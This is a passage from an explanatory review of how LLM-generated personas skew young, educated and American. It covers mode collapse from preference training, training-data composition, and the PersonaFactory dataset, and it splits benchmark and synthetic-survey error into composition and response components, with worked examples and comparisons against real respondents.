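| Llama before further training | 4,551 | 629 | 1,271 |
| Fine-tuning, offline | 9,958 | 910 | 2,089 |
| Preference training, offline | 9,925 | 1,036 | 2,771 |
| Fine-tuning, online | 9,954 | 689 | 1,937 |
| Preference training, online | 9,999 | 319 | 1,082 |

The percentages make the untrained model look more diverse than it was. Its share of unique cities was 13.8%, compared with 6.9% after online fine-tuning, but it gave fewer than half as many valid replies, and values repeat less often in a smaller sample. The four trained models are easier to compare because almost all their replies were valid. Online preference training produced fewer than half as many unique cities as online fine-tuning, while offline preference training produced slightly more than offline fine-tuning.

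The online training rewarded replies only for their format, so a reply about a baker in Lagos could earn as much as one about an engineer in Boston, yet the number of cities still fell. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that when several replies earn the same reward, concentrating on one of them is an optimal solution. Online training can also reinforce the loss of variety, because the model learns from its own replies.

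This is good evidence that preference training can reduce the variety of invented people. It is weaker evidence about demographic skew, because the request did not include age or education, and the number of different cities does not show how many people come from each country.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

In ordinary preference training, the answers also differ in how much people like them, and a mathematical result shows why this matters. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With this penalty, the ideal probability of an answer $x$ after training is

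$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the answer's probability in the starting model, $R(x)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual way to estimate rewards sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log odds that a rater prefers the first.

Suppose a model is equally likely to invent a 30-year-old designer or a retired bus driver, and 60% of raters prefer the designer, which is odds of 1.5 to one. After ideal training, the model's odds of inventing the designer are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to one, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength. Lanchantin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which acts like a very low temperature and raises the odds to about 58 to one, so the model invents the designer 98% of the time.

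*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves the general result that a trained model produces the majority's preferred answer far more often than the majority's size justifies. Real training stops short of the ideal solution the proof assumes, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, drawing on earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this also holds for personas, preference training would make common characters even more common. This is an inference, because raters in these comparisons were not choosing between people of different ages or backgrounds.

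Post-training also does not always move models towards the same answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how 15 base models and their post-trained versions picked a number. Post-training concentrated the answers on a number, but that number varied between models, and the base model's answers did not predict it. Invented people follow a similar pattern. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that each company's models have their own stock characters, and that one name, Aris Thorne, reached a concentration of 93% with Gemini. This would fit the different age peaks of the patients that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini invented.

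### What the training text can explain

Post-training can explain why a model keeps generating the same persona, but not why that persona is so often young, educated and American. The usual explanation is that such people are overrepresented in the training text.

The evidence is strongest for country. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, was in English, followed by Russian with 6.5%. In C4, an older filtered version, an estimated 51.3% of the content came from servers in the United States and 3.4% from servers in India. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the English part of C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. The multilingual version has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a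 language with tens of millions of speakers.

The best evidence on occupations comes from people's descriptions of themselves. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites. About 2.6 million of the sites belonged to individuals, and 1.1 million of these people described themselves as artists, writers, photographers or others working in the arts, media or sport. Counsellors, teachers, programmers and engineers were also common. The second-largest category, "production", included designers and engineers as well as mechanics.

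Developers filter web text before training, which shifts its demographic mix a little further. One widely used set of rules removed 31% of the pages from eastern Asia and 26% of those from northern Europe, a small gap compared with the imbalance that already existed. Removal rates varied more by occupation, from 16% of counsellors' pages to 42% of jewellery designers'. Lucy and colleagues suspect that pages about visual work contain too little ordinary text to pass the filter.

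These figures describe people who write websites, but a model also learns about many people who do not. They also do not cover age. Moreover, a model does not simply reproduce the proportions in its training text. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four models as in contemporary novels. They could search the post-training data of one of the models, OLMo 3, and found that only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 most typical words, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse", compared with 88% of the models' own stories.

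The share of such stories rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference training data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models towards the safest examples, because many of the others contained adult content or copyrighted characters. A few thousand examples may therefore influence a model more than billions of web pages do.

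The link between training text and the demographics of personas remains an inference. A proper test would train the same model on texts with different demographic mixes and compare the resulting personas. The share of personas who are American also varies widely between models and prompts, so the make-up of the training text cannot be the only cause.

### Seed texts, filters and fixed lists

Some designers try to get more variety by giving the model a different text each time. For PersonaHub, a very large collection of short personas, a model inferred what kind of person would go with each of many web pages. The personas therefore depend on the choice of pages. A page about database errors suggests a programmer, but few pages suggest a warehouse packer.

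*CUPID* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants, reports that PersonaHub concentrated heavily on certain occupations. The benchmark instead drew from 115 hand-picked common occupation words, which spread the personas across the list but left out every job not on it. Nobody has shown how much of PersonaHub's concentration came from the web pages and how much from the model.

The task can skew personas in the same way as a seed text. A request for a patient produced older people than a request based on a personality questionnaire, and stories about careers had younger characters than stories about new technology. This cause has better support than most because researchers varied the subject directly.

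Designers often then filter out personas whose attributes seem to contradict each other, as in the PERSONA testbed. A model may wrongly treat rare combinations, such as a 70-year-old student or a programmer who dislikes computers, as impossible.

The share of personas rejected limits how much filtering can skew a set. PersonaFactory's developers generated 795,743 candidates and released 743,010, removing 6.6%. That cannot change any group's share by more than 6.6 percentage points, so these filters cannot have turned a balanced set into a badly skewed one. They could, however, have eliminated a group that made up 5% of the candidates. The developers also repaired some profiles, raising digital skills that seemed implausibly low for people in technical jobs and rewriting job titles that did not suit the person's age. Such repairs reduce the number of unusual personas without lowering the total.

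Designers set other limits directly. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tests models on prompts in different writing styles, starts with PersonaHub descriptions and adds one attribute at a time. Age can be teenager, adult or elderly, education can be less than high school, high school or college, and native language can be Chinese, English or Spanish. These lists ensure that some personas are older or left school early, but they omit languages such as Hindi and Arabic. Before adding the attributes, the researchers checked by hand that the descriptions would not contradict them. A surgeon cannot be a teenager or have left school early, so a strict check would exclude surgeons from every version.

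### PersonaFactory

PersonaFactory is a useful case because several of these causes operate in one dataset and Doan and colleagues publish their prompts. Besides the country, region and occupation from the fixed grid, the prompt gives the person's gender, exact age, attitude to AI and level of digital skill, with an instruction not to change them. The three models that wrote the profiles chose the person's education, but not their age or country.

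The quotas spread the personas widely, and the largest country has less than 4% of them.

| Country | Personas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 27,004 | 3.6% |
| China | 26,109 | 3.5% |
| India | 25,947 | 3.5% |
| Average of all 177 countries | 4,198 | 0.6% |

This is a large improvement on a set in which nearly everyone is American, but it does not match the world's population. China and India together have 7% of the personas but more than a third of the world's people, which alone puts the total variation distance at 0.26 or more. Indonesia has about a fifth as many people as India but slightly more personas, perhaps partly because the developers generated an extra batch of 108,929 candidates to extend coverage of Europe and Southeast Asia.

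The quotas were not equal, since the three largest countries each have more than six times the average number of personas. Equal quotas would have given every country 0.56% of the personas, with India getting as many as Malta. That would have matched the world even less well, with a distance of at least 0.32. Either arrangement could suit a stress test, but both give small countries far too much weight in an estimate of how well an assistant serves the world's population.

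The developers balanced attitudes to AI in the same way, so about a quarter of the personas are pragmatic, a quarter sceptical, a quarter enthusiastic and a quarter naive. These shares come from the design and are not an estimate of what people think about AI.

The program drew occupations independently of region. In early versions that did not separate the two, the models made too many Swiss people watchmakers or software engineers and gave too many people in eastern Europe and Asia jobs in agriculture. Separating the attributes removed these stereotypes, but it also removed real differences between countries, such as farming being more common in Ethiopia than in the Netherlands.

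The finished set is younger than a representative population. According to Doan and colleagues, it is also more educated and more digitally skilled, with a concentration of students and technology workers. Ages run from 18 to 80 and average 39.6, whereas they would average 49 if every age were equally likely. The prompt dictated each persona's age, so the program that supplied it is the most likely source of the age skew, unless the models often ignored the instruction. The set has no children because the developers considered it unethical to simulate them.

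The excess of educated people is harder to trace. The models generated each persona's education level, but the prompt required it to fit the persona's age and job. With so many students and technology workers, a model that assigned degrees at realistic rates for each job would still produce too many graduates. The models' own defaults may have added more. Separating the two effects would require comparing education levels within each occupation with official figures. Temperature probably contributed little, because the developers set it to 0.8 or 0.9. At 0.9, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 52%, 29% and 19%.

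The mix changes again when the personas are used. PersonaFactory rewrites existing conversations as if a persona had typed them, and it chooses each persona in one of two ways. The first method picks at random from the whole set, in which 19.6% are native English speakers. The second picks a persona who speaks the language of the conversation, and then matches by location or by how close the persona's description is to the subject. A question about Python code is therefore more likely to go to a programmer than to a bus driver. The second method produced 685,209 of the published conversations, and the personas in them may differ in age and education from the set as a whole.

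## How can a skewed persona set change a benchmark score?

An overall benchmark score is usually an average over the personas, such as the percentage of simulated customers whose problem an agent solves. Larger groups therefore affect it more. If an agent does better with young users than with old ones, a set with too many young personas makes the agent look better than it is.

### Separating the two errors

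Suppose we sort the personas into groups, such as age bands. Let $q_g$ be the share of personas in group $g$ and $\hat{s}_g$ their average score. The overall score is

$$\hat{S}=\sum_g q_g\hat{s}_g$$

The score we want uses the group's share of the target population, $p_g$, and the average score that its real members would produce, $s_g$:

$$S=\sum_g p_g s_g$$

Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, split the difference between the two by correcting the shares first and the scores second:

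$$\hat{S}-S=\underbrace{\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,\hat{s}_g}_{\text{composition error}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,(\hat{s}_g-s_g)}_{\text{response error}}$$

We can calculate the composition error from the persona set and official statistics alone, as long as every group has some personas. The response error depends on $s_g$, which we can only measure by testing real people. Two populations with identical demographics could still behave differently, so we cannot calculate this error from demographic data.

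The errors can also cancel. In an example from Hou and Wang, a population consists of two equal groups. In the first group, 30% would say yes to a question, and in the second, 70% would, which makes 50% overall. The persona set has 70% of its members in the first group and 30% in the second, and the model says yes for 40% of the first group's personas and 80% of the second's. The result is 52%, which is close to the true figure only because a composition error of −8 percentage points offsets most of a response error of +10. Correcting only the group shares would raise the estimate to 60%, further from the true 50%. A close match with a human average is therefore weak evidence that the persona set is sound.

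### Two agents that change places

To isolate composition error, suppose the simulation is perfect, so every persona produces the same score as a real person of that age. The table uses the same invented population and skewed persona set as before, and adds the success rates of two invented agents.

| Age | Population | Personas | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
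| 40–64 | 38% | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| 65+ | 22% | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| Overall, on the personas | | | 77.8% | 73.8% |
| Overall, in the population | | | 69.6% | 73.2% |

Agent A scores 4.0 points higher than agent B on the personas but 3.6 points lower in the population. Agent A's composition error is 8.2 points, compared with 0.6 for agent B, which does about equally well with everyone.

Both agents faced the same personas, but this did not make the comparison fair. If $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the two agents' scores in group $g$, the composition error in A's lead over B is

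$$\sum_g (q_g-p_g)(a_g-b_g)$$

This is always zero only if A's lead is the same in every group. Here A is 6 points ahead among people under 40, 3 points behind in the middle group and 22 points behind among the oldest. Using the same personas for both agents is still good practice, because it stops one of them from getting the harder customers by chance.

Similarly, a response error that helps both agents equally, such as simulated users being too patient, disappears from the comparison. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error cancels when six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries. The models shared much of their error, and about two-thirds of the shared part was the same in every country. The average error was 19.9 percentage points for a single country's figure and 16.6 for the difference between two countries, so comparing countries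 removed only a small part of it.

Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than this invented example implies. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that when other researchers rebuilt ImageNet from new photographs, accuracy fell by 11–14% but the order of the models stayed the same. The formula predicts this result if the better models were better on most kinds of photograph.

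People's opinions of chatbots vary by demographic group, especially by age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, two at a time. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth.

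Many of the lower-ranked models scored too closely to separate, so chance accounts for some of this movement. But the demographic groups were similar in size, and chance would have affected the political and ethnic rankings too. The study measured which model people preferred, not whether it completed their task. Even so, a test with mostly young participants would have put Magistral Medium near the top, and Petrova and colleagues could see the difference only because they recruited enough older people.

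### How large the composition error can be

The total variation distance (TVD) between the personas and the population limits the composition error. In the example, people under 40 are overrepresented by 40 percentage points, and agent A succeeds with them 80% of the time. They replace 19 points of people aged 40 to 64 and 21 points of people over 65, with whom its average success rate is 59.5%. The composition error is the TVD multiplied by the difference between these rates, or 0.40 × (80 − 59.5) = 8.2 points.

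The surplus personas cannot score higher than the best group, and the missing people cannot score lower than the worst. This gives the general limit:

$$|\text{composition error}|\le \mathrm{TVD}\times\left(\max_g \hat{s}_g-\min_g \hat{s}_g\right)$$

For agent A the limit is 0.40 × 30 = 12 points, and for agent B it is 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 points. The same reasoning applies to A's lead over B, which ranges from +6 to −22, a span of 28 points. The skew can therefore shift the lead by up to 0.40 × 28 = 11.2 points, and the actual shift is 7.6 points.

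Without scores for each group, we have to assume the widest possible gap between the best and worst groups. For a success rate this is 100 points, so Song and Hong could convert a TVD of 0.0181 for the Korean personas into a limit of 1.81 points. If the best and worst groups were 30 points apart, the limit would be about half a point. For a judge's rating from 1 to 4, the widest gap is 3, so a TVD of 0.40 could change the average by at most 1.2.

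The limit covers only the groups used to calculate the TVD. If everyone over 65 in a persona set is a graduate, their average score may be too high even when each behaves exactly like a real older graduate. The formula will count this as response error because it groups people only by age.

A study with real users illustrates why the choice of groups matters. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people to complete τ-bench's shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. These were its success rates with American participants:

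| Age | White speakers of Standard American English | Black speakers of African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% |

Among speakers of Standard American English, the age groups are only 3.0 points apart, so even a TVD of 0.40 in their ages could change the average by no more than 1.2 points. But among people aged 55 and over, the two dialects are almost 19 points apart. If a persona set matched the population's ages but everyone in it wrote Standard American English, it would overstate the agent's success, and checking the ages would not reveal the problem.

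These rates are imprecise. Most groups had about 40 people, the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had 22, and each person completed only four tasks. The measured rates were nearly flat across age groups, but the true rates could differ by several points.

### More personas, or none at all

Composition error does not shrink as a persona set grows. A test of agent A on 10,000 personas from the same skewed generator would still give a success rate of about 77.8%, with a margin of error below one percentage point, although the true rate is 69.6%. Repeating the test with the same personas helps even less, because it averages out differences between each persona's conversations without adding new personas.

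Larger samples can make the margin of error more misleading. Hou and Wang consider a question to which 45% of real people would say yes, while a model says yes 50% of the time. A 95% confidence interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of cases with 100 generated answers, but in only 10.9% with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the model's 50%.

A shortage of personas in one group also makes that group's score imprecise. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, a 2024 paper on applying study results to a wider public, divides that public into well-represented, underrepresented and unrepresented groups. In a set of 1,000 personas with the invented age mix, only ten are 65 or over. A success rate of 50% among ten personas has a margin of error of about 31 points, so we would know very little about how well agent A works for older users.

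If the set has no older personas, the agents' success rates with that group are unknown. The two younger groups contribute 58.6 points to agent A's score in the population, and the oldest group, which is 22% of the population, could add anywhere from 0 to 22 points. Agent A's overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 58.6% to 80.6%, and agent B's from 57.3% to 79.3%.

The data are still useful because they show that agent A is the better choice for the whole population unless agent B's success rate among older people is at least 5.7 points higher. A developer may have good reason to think such a gap is likely or unlikely, but can't use these personas to check. Extending the trend from 80% and 70% would suggest a rate of 60% for the oldest group, but the actual rate in this example is 50%.

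### When skew does no harm

Skew causes no composition error if every group has the same score. Equal scores are plausible for some measures, such as whether an agent charges the right amount once a customer has confirmed an order. To check, a tester needs enough personas in each group to compare scores between groups. But equal scores among personas don't guarantee equal scores among real people. A simulator that makes everyone write clear, polite messages could produce identical results for all ages because it has removed the differences in writing that affect scores.

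Skew can also leave a benchmark score unchanged by chance. If the surplus personas have the same average score as the people they replace, the composition error is zero even though the groups differ. Testers can't count on this when they evaluate a new agent.

The other safe option is to limit the claim to people the set represents. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) calls them the "transportable population", meaning everyone in the target who had some chance of being in the sample. A developer whose set has no personas over 65 could report results for adults under 65 only. The proportions among the remaining groups still matter. In the invented population, agent A succeeds with 75.1% of people under 65, but the skewed set gives 78.1% because it has too few people aged 40 to 64. A is still the better agent for people under 65, because agent B succeeds with 73.5% of them.

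*Transportability without positivity* (2023), which deals with the same problem in public health, argues that narrowing the target population leaves the original question unanswered. This is a serious drawback for a phone company, because its older customers will call even if the agent was never tested on them. It matters much less for a website aimed at young professionals.

### What a score can support

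Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps, borrowed from educational and psychological testing: state the conclusion, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

The conclusion that agent A solves 78% of customers' problems depends on three assumptions: that the personas' ages match the customers' or age makes no difference, that simulated customers succeed as often as real ones, and that the tasks are typical. The table of ages and scores contradicts the first assumption, so the benchmark supports only the narrower conclusion that agent A solves about 80% of problems for simulated users under 40.

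*Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks it reviewed came with a justification of why they are a valid measure.

How much the mix of personas matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. The table gives made-up examples of conclusions for the four uses of personas described earlier. "Coverage" means that the set includes enough personas from every relevant group, in any proportions.

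| Use | Needs population shares | Needs only coverage | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents | The agent solves 78% of customers' problems | Its success rate is at least 70% in every age group | It can cancel the wrong order |
| Personalisation | Customers would rate it 3.4 out of 4 on average | It adapts to pensioners as well as to students | It sometimes invents facts about a user |
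| Simulated surveys | 31% of adults would buy the product | Older people are less interested than younger people | One question has two possible meanings |
| Pluralistic alignment | The model suits 70% of the public | It suits every religious group equally well | It can adapt an answer to stated values |

Each conclusion in the last column needs only one clear example, which a person can check. A skewed set can provide that example, although it will miss faults that affect only groups missing from the set. Li and colleagues, who built MatrAIx, argue that an imperfect but diverse set of simulated users can expose problems before a product's release, whereas simulating a survey requires a sample calibrated to the population.

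An average can also reflect population shares that nobody chose. In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, each of the three persona settings accounts for about a third of the score. To estimate how many of a phone company's customers would get their phones repaired, we would need to know how many resemble the anxious librarian.

Claims about differences between groups don't depend on the groups' relative sizes, but they are very sensitive to response error. Hou and Wang give an example with two equal groups, in which 30% of one and 70% of the other would say yes. If a model predicts 50% for each, the overall figure is right but the 40-point difference is lost. Because a model can succeed on one measure and fail on another, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) tests separately whether it predicts individuals' answers, matches the overall distribution and preserves the links between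 answers and personal characteristics.

Personalisation benchmarks have a further weakness if the model under test, or a similar one, wrote the personas. An assistant that assumes its user is a graduate in their thirties will often be right if most of the personas fit that description. It would make more mistakes with a retired bus driver, but the set is likely to lack such people. The skew would therefore tend to raise the assistant's score, by an amount that depends on how often the assistant guesses instead of asking.

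## What have experiments found when synthetic people stand in for real ones?

Experiments that compare synthetic people with real ones mostly measure response error. Researchers take the demographic details of real respondents, or of a census sample, and have a model answer on their behalf. The mix of people is then right on those attributes, so any remaining gap between synthetic and real answers has another cause. It is much harder to find experiments that measure composition error, which requires changing only the sizes of the groups while keeping each group's simulated behaviour the same.

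### Adding detail to a representative sample

Li and colleagues at Columbia University tested what happens as a model writes more of each persona. They sampled 1,000 people per state from census data on the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state. Six openly available models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, then added detail in the steps described earlier, up to a free-form description, producing about a million personas in total.

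The clearest result comes from presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B generated personas and simulated their votes, the personas with only census details came closest to the real 2024 vote. As the model added more detail, the simulated electorate moved further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state, including the 31 she lost in the real election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, although the models' training text probably included the real results.

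Li and colleagues also had each model vote on behalf of personas that the other models had written. They scored every simulation as one minus the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real support. In a two-way vote, that distance is the gap between the two percentages, so a state that voted 48% Democratic in reality and 60% in the simulation would score 0.88. They conclude that the bias isn't specific to one model, but its direction can vary. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

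The shares of age, sex, race and state were the same at every level of detail, so they cannot explain the drift. The model may have made too many personas Democrats or graduates, which would be composition error in the attributes it chose. Or it may have cast Democratic votes on behalf of personas whose real counterparts would have voted Republican, which would be response error. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Comparing the party affiliations the model wrote with each state's real ones would help, but Li and colleagues concentrated on the tone of the descriptions.

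The census also describes residents rather than voters, and turnout differs between groups. This mismatch could make even the plain personas' result wrong, but it affects personas at every level of detail equally.

The drift also appeared beyond elections, on 20 questions about subjects such as shopping, education and films. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, to value the humanities over science and engineering, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so we don't know whether the personas' answers moved away from those of real people.

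The study did have human answers for OpinionQA, a collection of questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It used 500 of these questions, on 15 topics, and calculated how closely each type of persona's answers matched the public's. The type of persona mattered more on some topics than on others. The study charts these scores by topic but gives no overall figure, so they are weaker evidence of a steady decline than the election results. All the models are also several generations old.

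Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic polls missed the margin in 14 Senate races by 8.3 percentage points, against 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The comparison covers few races, and Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people. Final margins also cannot show whether the error came from who the synthetic voters were or from how they voted.

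### Can models beat the survey average?

A stricter test measures how well a model predicts the answers of particular groups. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto compared their answers with real ones from ten surveys in the United States and Canada, on seven topics that ranged from health and crime to technology. The models were less accurate than a simple rule that predicts every group will give the survey's average answer.

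For example, suppose 50% of the public support a policy, including 46% of people without a degree and 56% of graduates. The rule predicts 50% for both groups and is wrong by 4 and 6 points. A model that predicts 58% and 72% is correct that support is higher among graduates, but it is wrong by 12 and 16 points.

The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the real survey result, which a company that simulates customers to avoid running a survey wouldn't have. A model that loses to the rule may therefore still be useful, but the loss means the demographic details in its prompt added less accuracy than the survey average alone would have.

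Ratto's test isolates response error because it scores each group's answers separately, so the sizes of the groups don't matter. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Several of these groups are also underrepresented in the persona sets that models invent. Restoring them to their proper share reduces composition error but gives more weight to the least accurate answers, so it could increase the response error in the overall score.

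The mistakes were also irregular. Depending on the topic, the models made groups too similar or too different, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They erased real differences in access to services. Sometimes two models distorted the same group's answer to the same question in different ways.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) found much the same with another set of tests. The survey average matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 combinations. It scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on the accuracy measure without using any demographic information, so a model with an accuracy of 0.9 may capture nothing about how groups differ. In 30 combinations, the predicted patterns of difference had zero or very slightly negative correlation with the real ones.

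The newest models do somewhat better. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested eleven GPT and Claude models on twenty groups, such as younger voters and party members. It expresses accuracy as an equivalent number of real respondents from the group, and by this measure the survey average is worth 15.

| Model | Without the real overall result | With the real overall result |
|---|---|---|
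| GPT-6-luna | 6 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 163 |

Claude Fable 5.2 unaided was more accurate than the survey average, but only about as accurate as a random sample of 27 people, which has a margin of error of about 19 points. For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close to everyone else's, the survey average was as accurate as a random sample of 179 people, while the best unaided model was only as accurate as a sample of 34.

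All eleven models beat the average once the prompt included the survey's real overall result. This fits the close correlation, 0.68 to 0.89, between a model's errors for a group and its errors for the whole population. A model that overestimates support for a policy among young people, for example, usually overestimates it in the whole population too. The models seem able to estimate the gaps between groups better than their raw answers suggest, but they need a real survey result to do so. Zerhoudi found that these shared errors cancelled out less when comparing countries, so the effect may depend on which groups are compared.

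European data also show that models can often predict whether a group falls above or below the national figure. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) examined 382 cases in which a group differed from the national figure by more than sampling noise. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right in about 79–83% of them, counting an answer exactly at the national figure as half right. Guessing would score 50%, and a statistical model based on demographics scored 77%. This is consistent with Ratto's result, since the model in the invented example also got the direction right.

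Richer information about real people does not guarantee accurate answers either. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested "digital twins", simulated respondents based on real people's profiles, for Pew Research Center. The twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Because the profiles came from real people, these errors cannot be the result of inventing a population with too many young graduates. The poor estimates for Republicans also fit the leftward drift in the Columbia elections.

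By contrast, *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they are, even when given real respondents' demographic records. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. The two studies used different questions and models, and Ratto saw both kinds of error within one study, depending on the topic. A single correction, such as widening every gap by a fixed amount, probably would not work for all questions.

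It is also uncertain how much a demographic persona helps. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared models' answers with those of real respondents from the American part of the World Values Survey in more than 70,000 cases. Giving two openly available models a persona with several attributes brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match significantly worse. Most questions barely changed, and the match worsened mainly on a few questions and for underrepresented groups, so an average over all the questions would hide the effect. The demographics again came from real respondents, so this study also measures response error.

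### How much do demographics explain?

The wrong mix of personas would do little harm if people's answers hardly depended on their demographics. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers built SCOPE at the software company Salesforce. It is a set of personas based on 124 Americans who each completed a two-hour, 141-question survey about their background, personality, values, habits and life story.

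For each of the 7,626 possible pairs of participants, the researchers measured how similar the two people were on 13 demographic variables and in their answers to 134 questions. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.132, which means demographic similarity accounted for 1.7% of the variation in answer similarity (0.132 squared; the paper gives about 1.5%). Two people of the same age, sex and education were therefore only slightly more likely to answer alike than two people with little in common.

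The researchers then had seven models answer as these participants, using different parts of their profiles. When GPT-4o had only demographics, its answers had a correlation of about 0.27, twice the human figure. It treated people with similar demographics as much more alike than they were. In the table, "excess link" is the percentage by which the model's correlation is above or below the human one.

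| What GPT-4o received | Answers exactly right | Excess link |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20.5% | – |
| Demographics | 35.1% | +101% |
| Demographics and personality traits | 38.6% | +76% |
| Demographics and life narratives | 37.7% | −8% |
| All the profile sections used for personas | 39.7% | −6% |
| Traits and narratives only | 39.7% | −56% |

Demographics raised accuracy by almost 15 points, while everything else together added fewer than 5. But traits and narratives did equally well without demographics, perhaps because a life story often reveals someone's job and background.

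GPT-4o overstated the link between demographics and answers much more for some groups. Among the 18 Asian participants, demographic similarity was unrelated to how similar people's answers were, but the correlation was 0.22 when GPT-4o simulated the same people from demographics alone. This error lies in the responses rather than the demographic mix, because each persona stood in for a real participant. Eighteen people are too few for a precise figure, and the full sample was a third White, well below the national share.

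Salesforce's comparison with outside data is harder to interpret. On 441 questions from SimBench, GPT-4o chose a group's most common answer 58% of the time with full SCOPE personas, 52% with demographics only and 50% with NVIDIA's American personas. The SCOPE and NVIDIA sets differ in both the people they contain and how those people are described, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A set could also score perfectly without reproducing any disagreement within a group, for example if every older persona gave the most common answer among older people.

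Other research also finds a weak link between demographics and individual answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier in which variables such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks.

Even when demographics explain such a small share of the variation in people's answers, a demographically skewed set of personas can bias the overall result. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 40% of one and 60% of the other would say yes to a question. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in individual answers. But if 90% of the personas belong to the second group, a simulation that reproduces each group's answers perfectly will show 58% support instead of the true 50%. With two equal groups and an even split overall, the share of variation explained is the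 square of the gap between the groups (here, 0.2² = 0.04), so a share of 10% would mean a gap of about 32 points.

Demographics can therefore predict one person's answers poorly and still matter for an average over thousands of people. The SCOPE figure also combines 134 questions, and demographics may matter a great deal for some and not at all for others, so a designer can't use the figure to judge whether age matters for a particular benchmark.

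### Real shoppers and simulated ones

All of this evidence concerns answers to questions, but a simulated customer has to hold a conversation, where mistakes can build up from one message to the next. In the closest test of an agent benchmark, Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used τ-bench's shopping tasks and automatic scoring, with GPT-4o as the agent in both cases.

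The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Before the comparison, they removed details about the customer's identity and behaviour from the instructions, so the simulated customer had no stated age, dialect or nationality.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average over the six levels was 50% by design, so the two look fairly close. To see whether they also agreed on which tasks were hard, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

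$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{i} w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|$$

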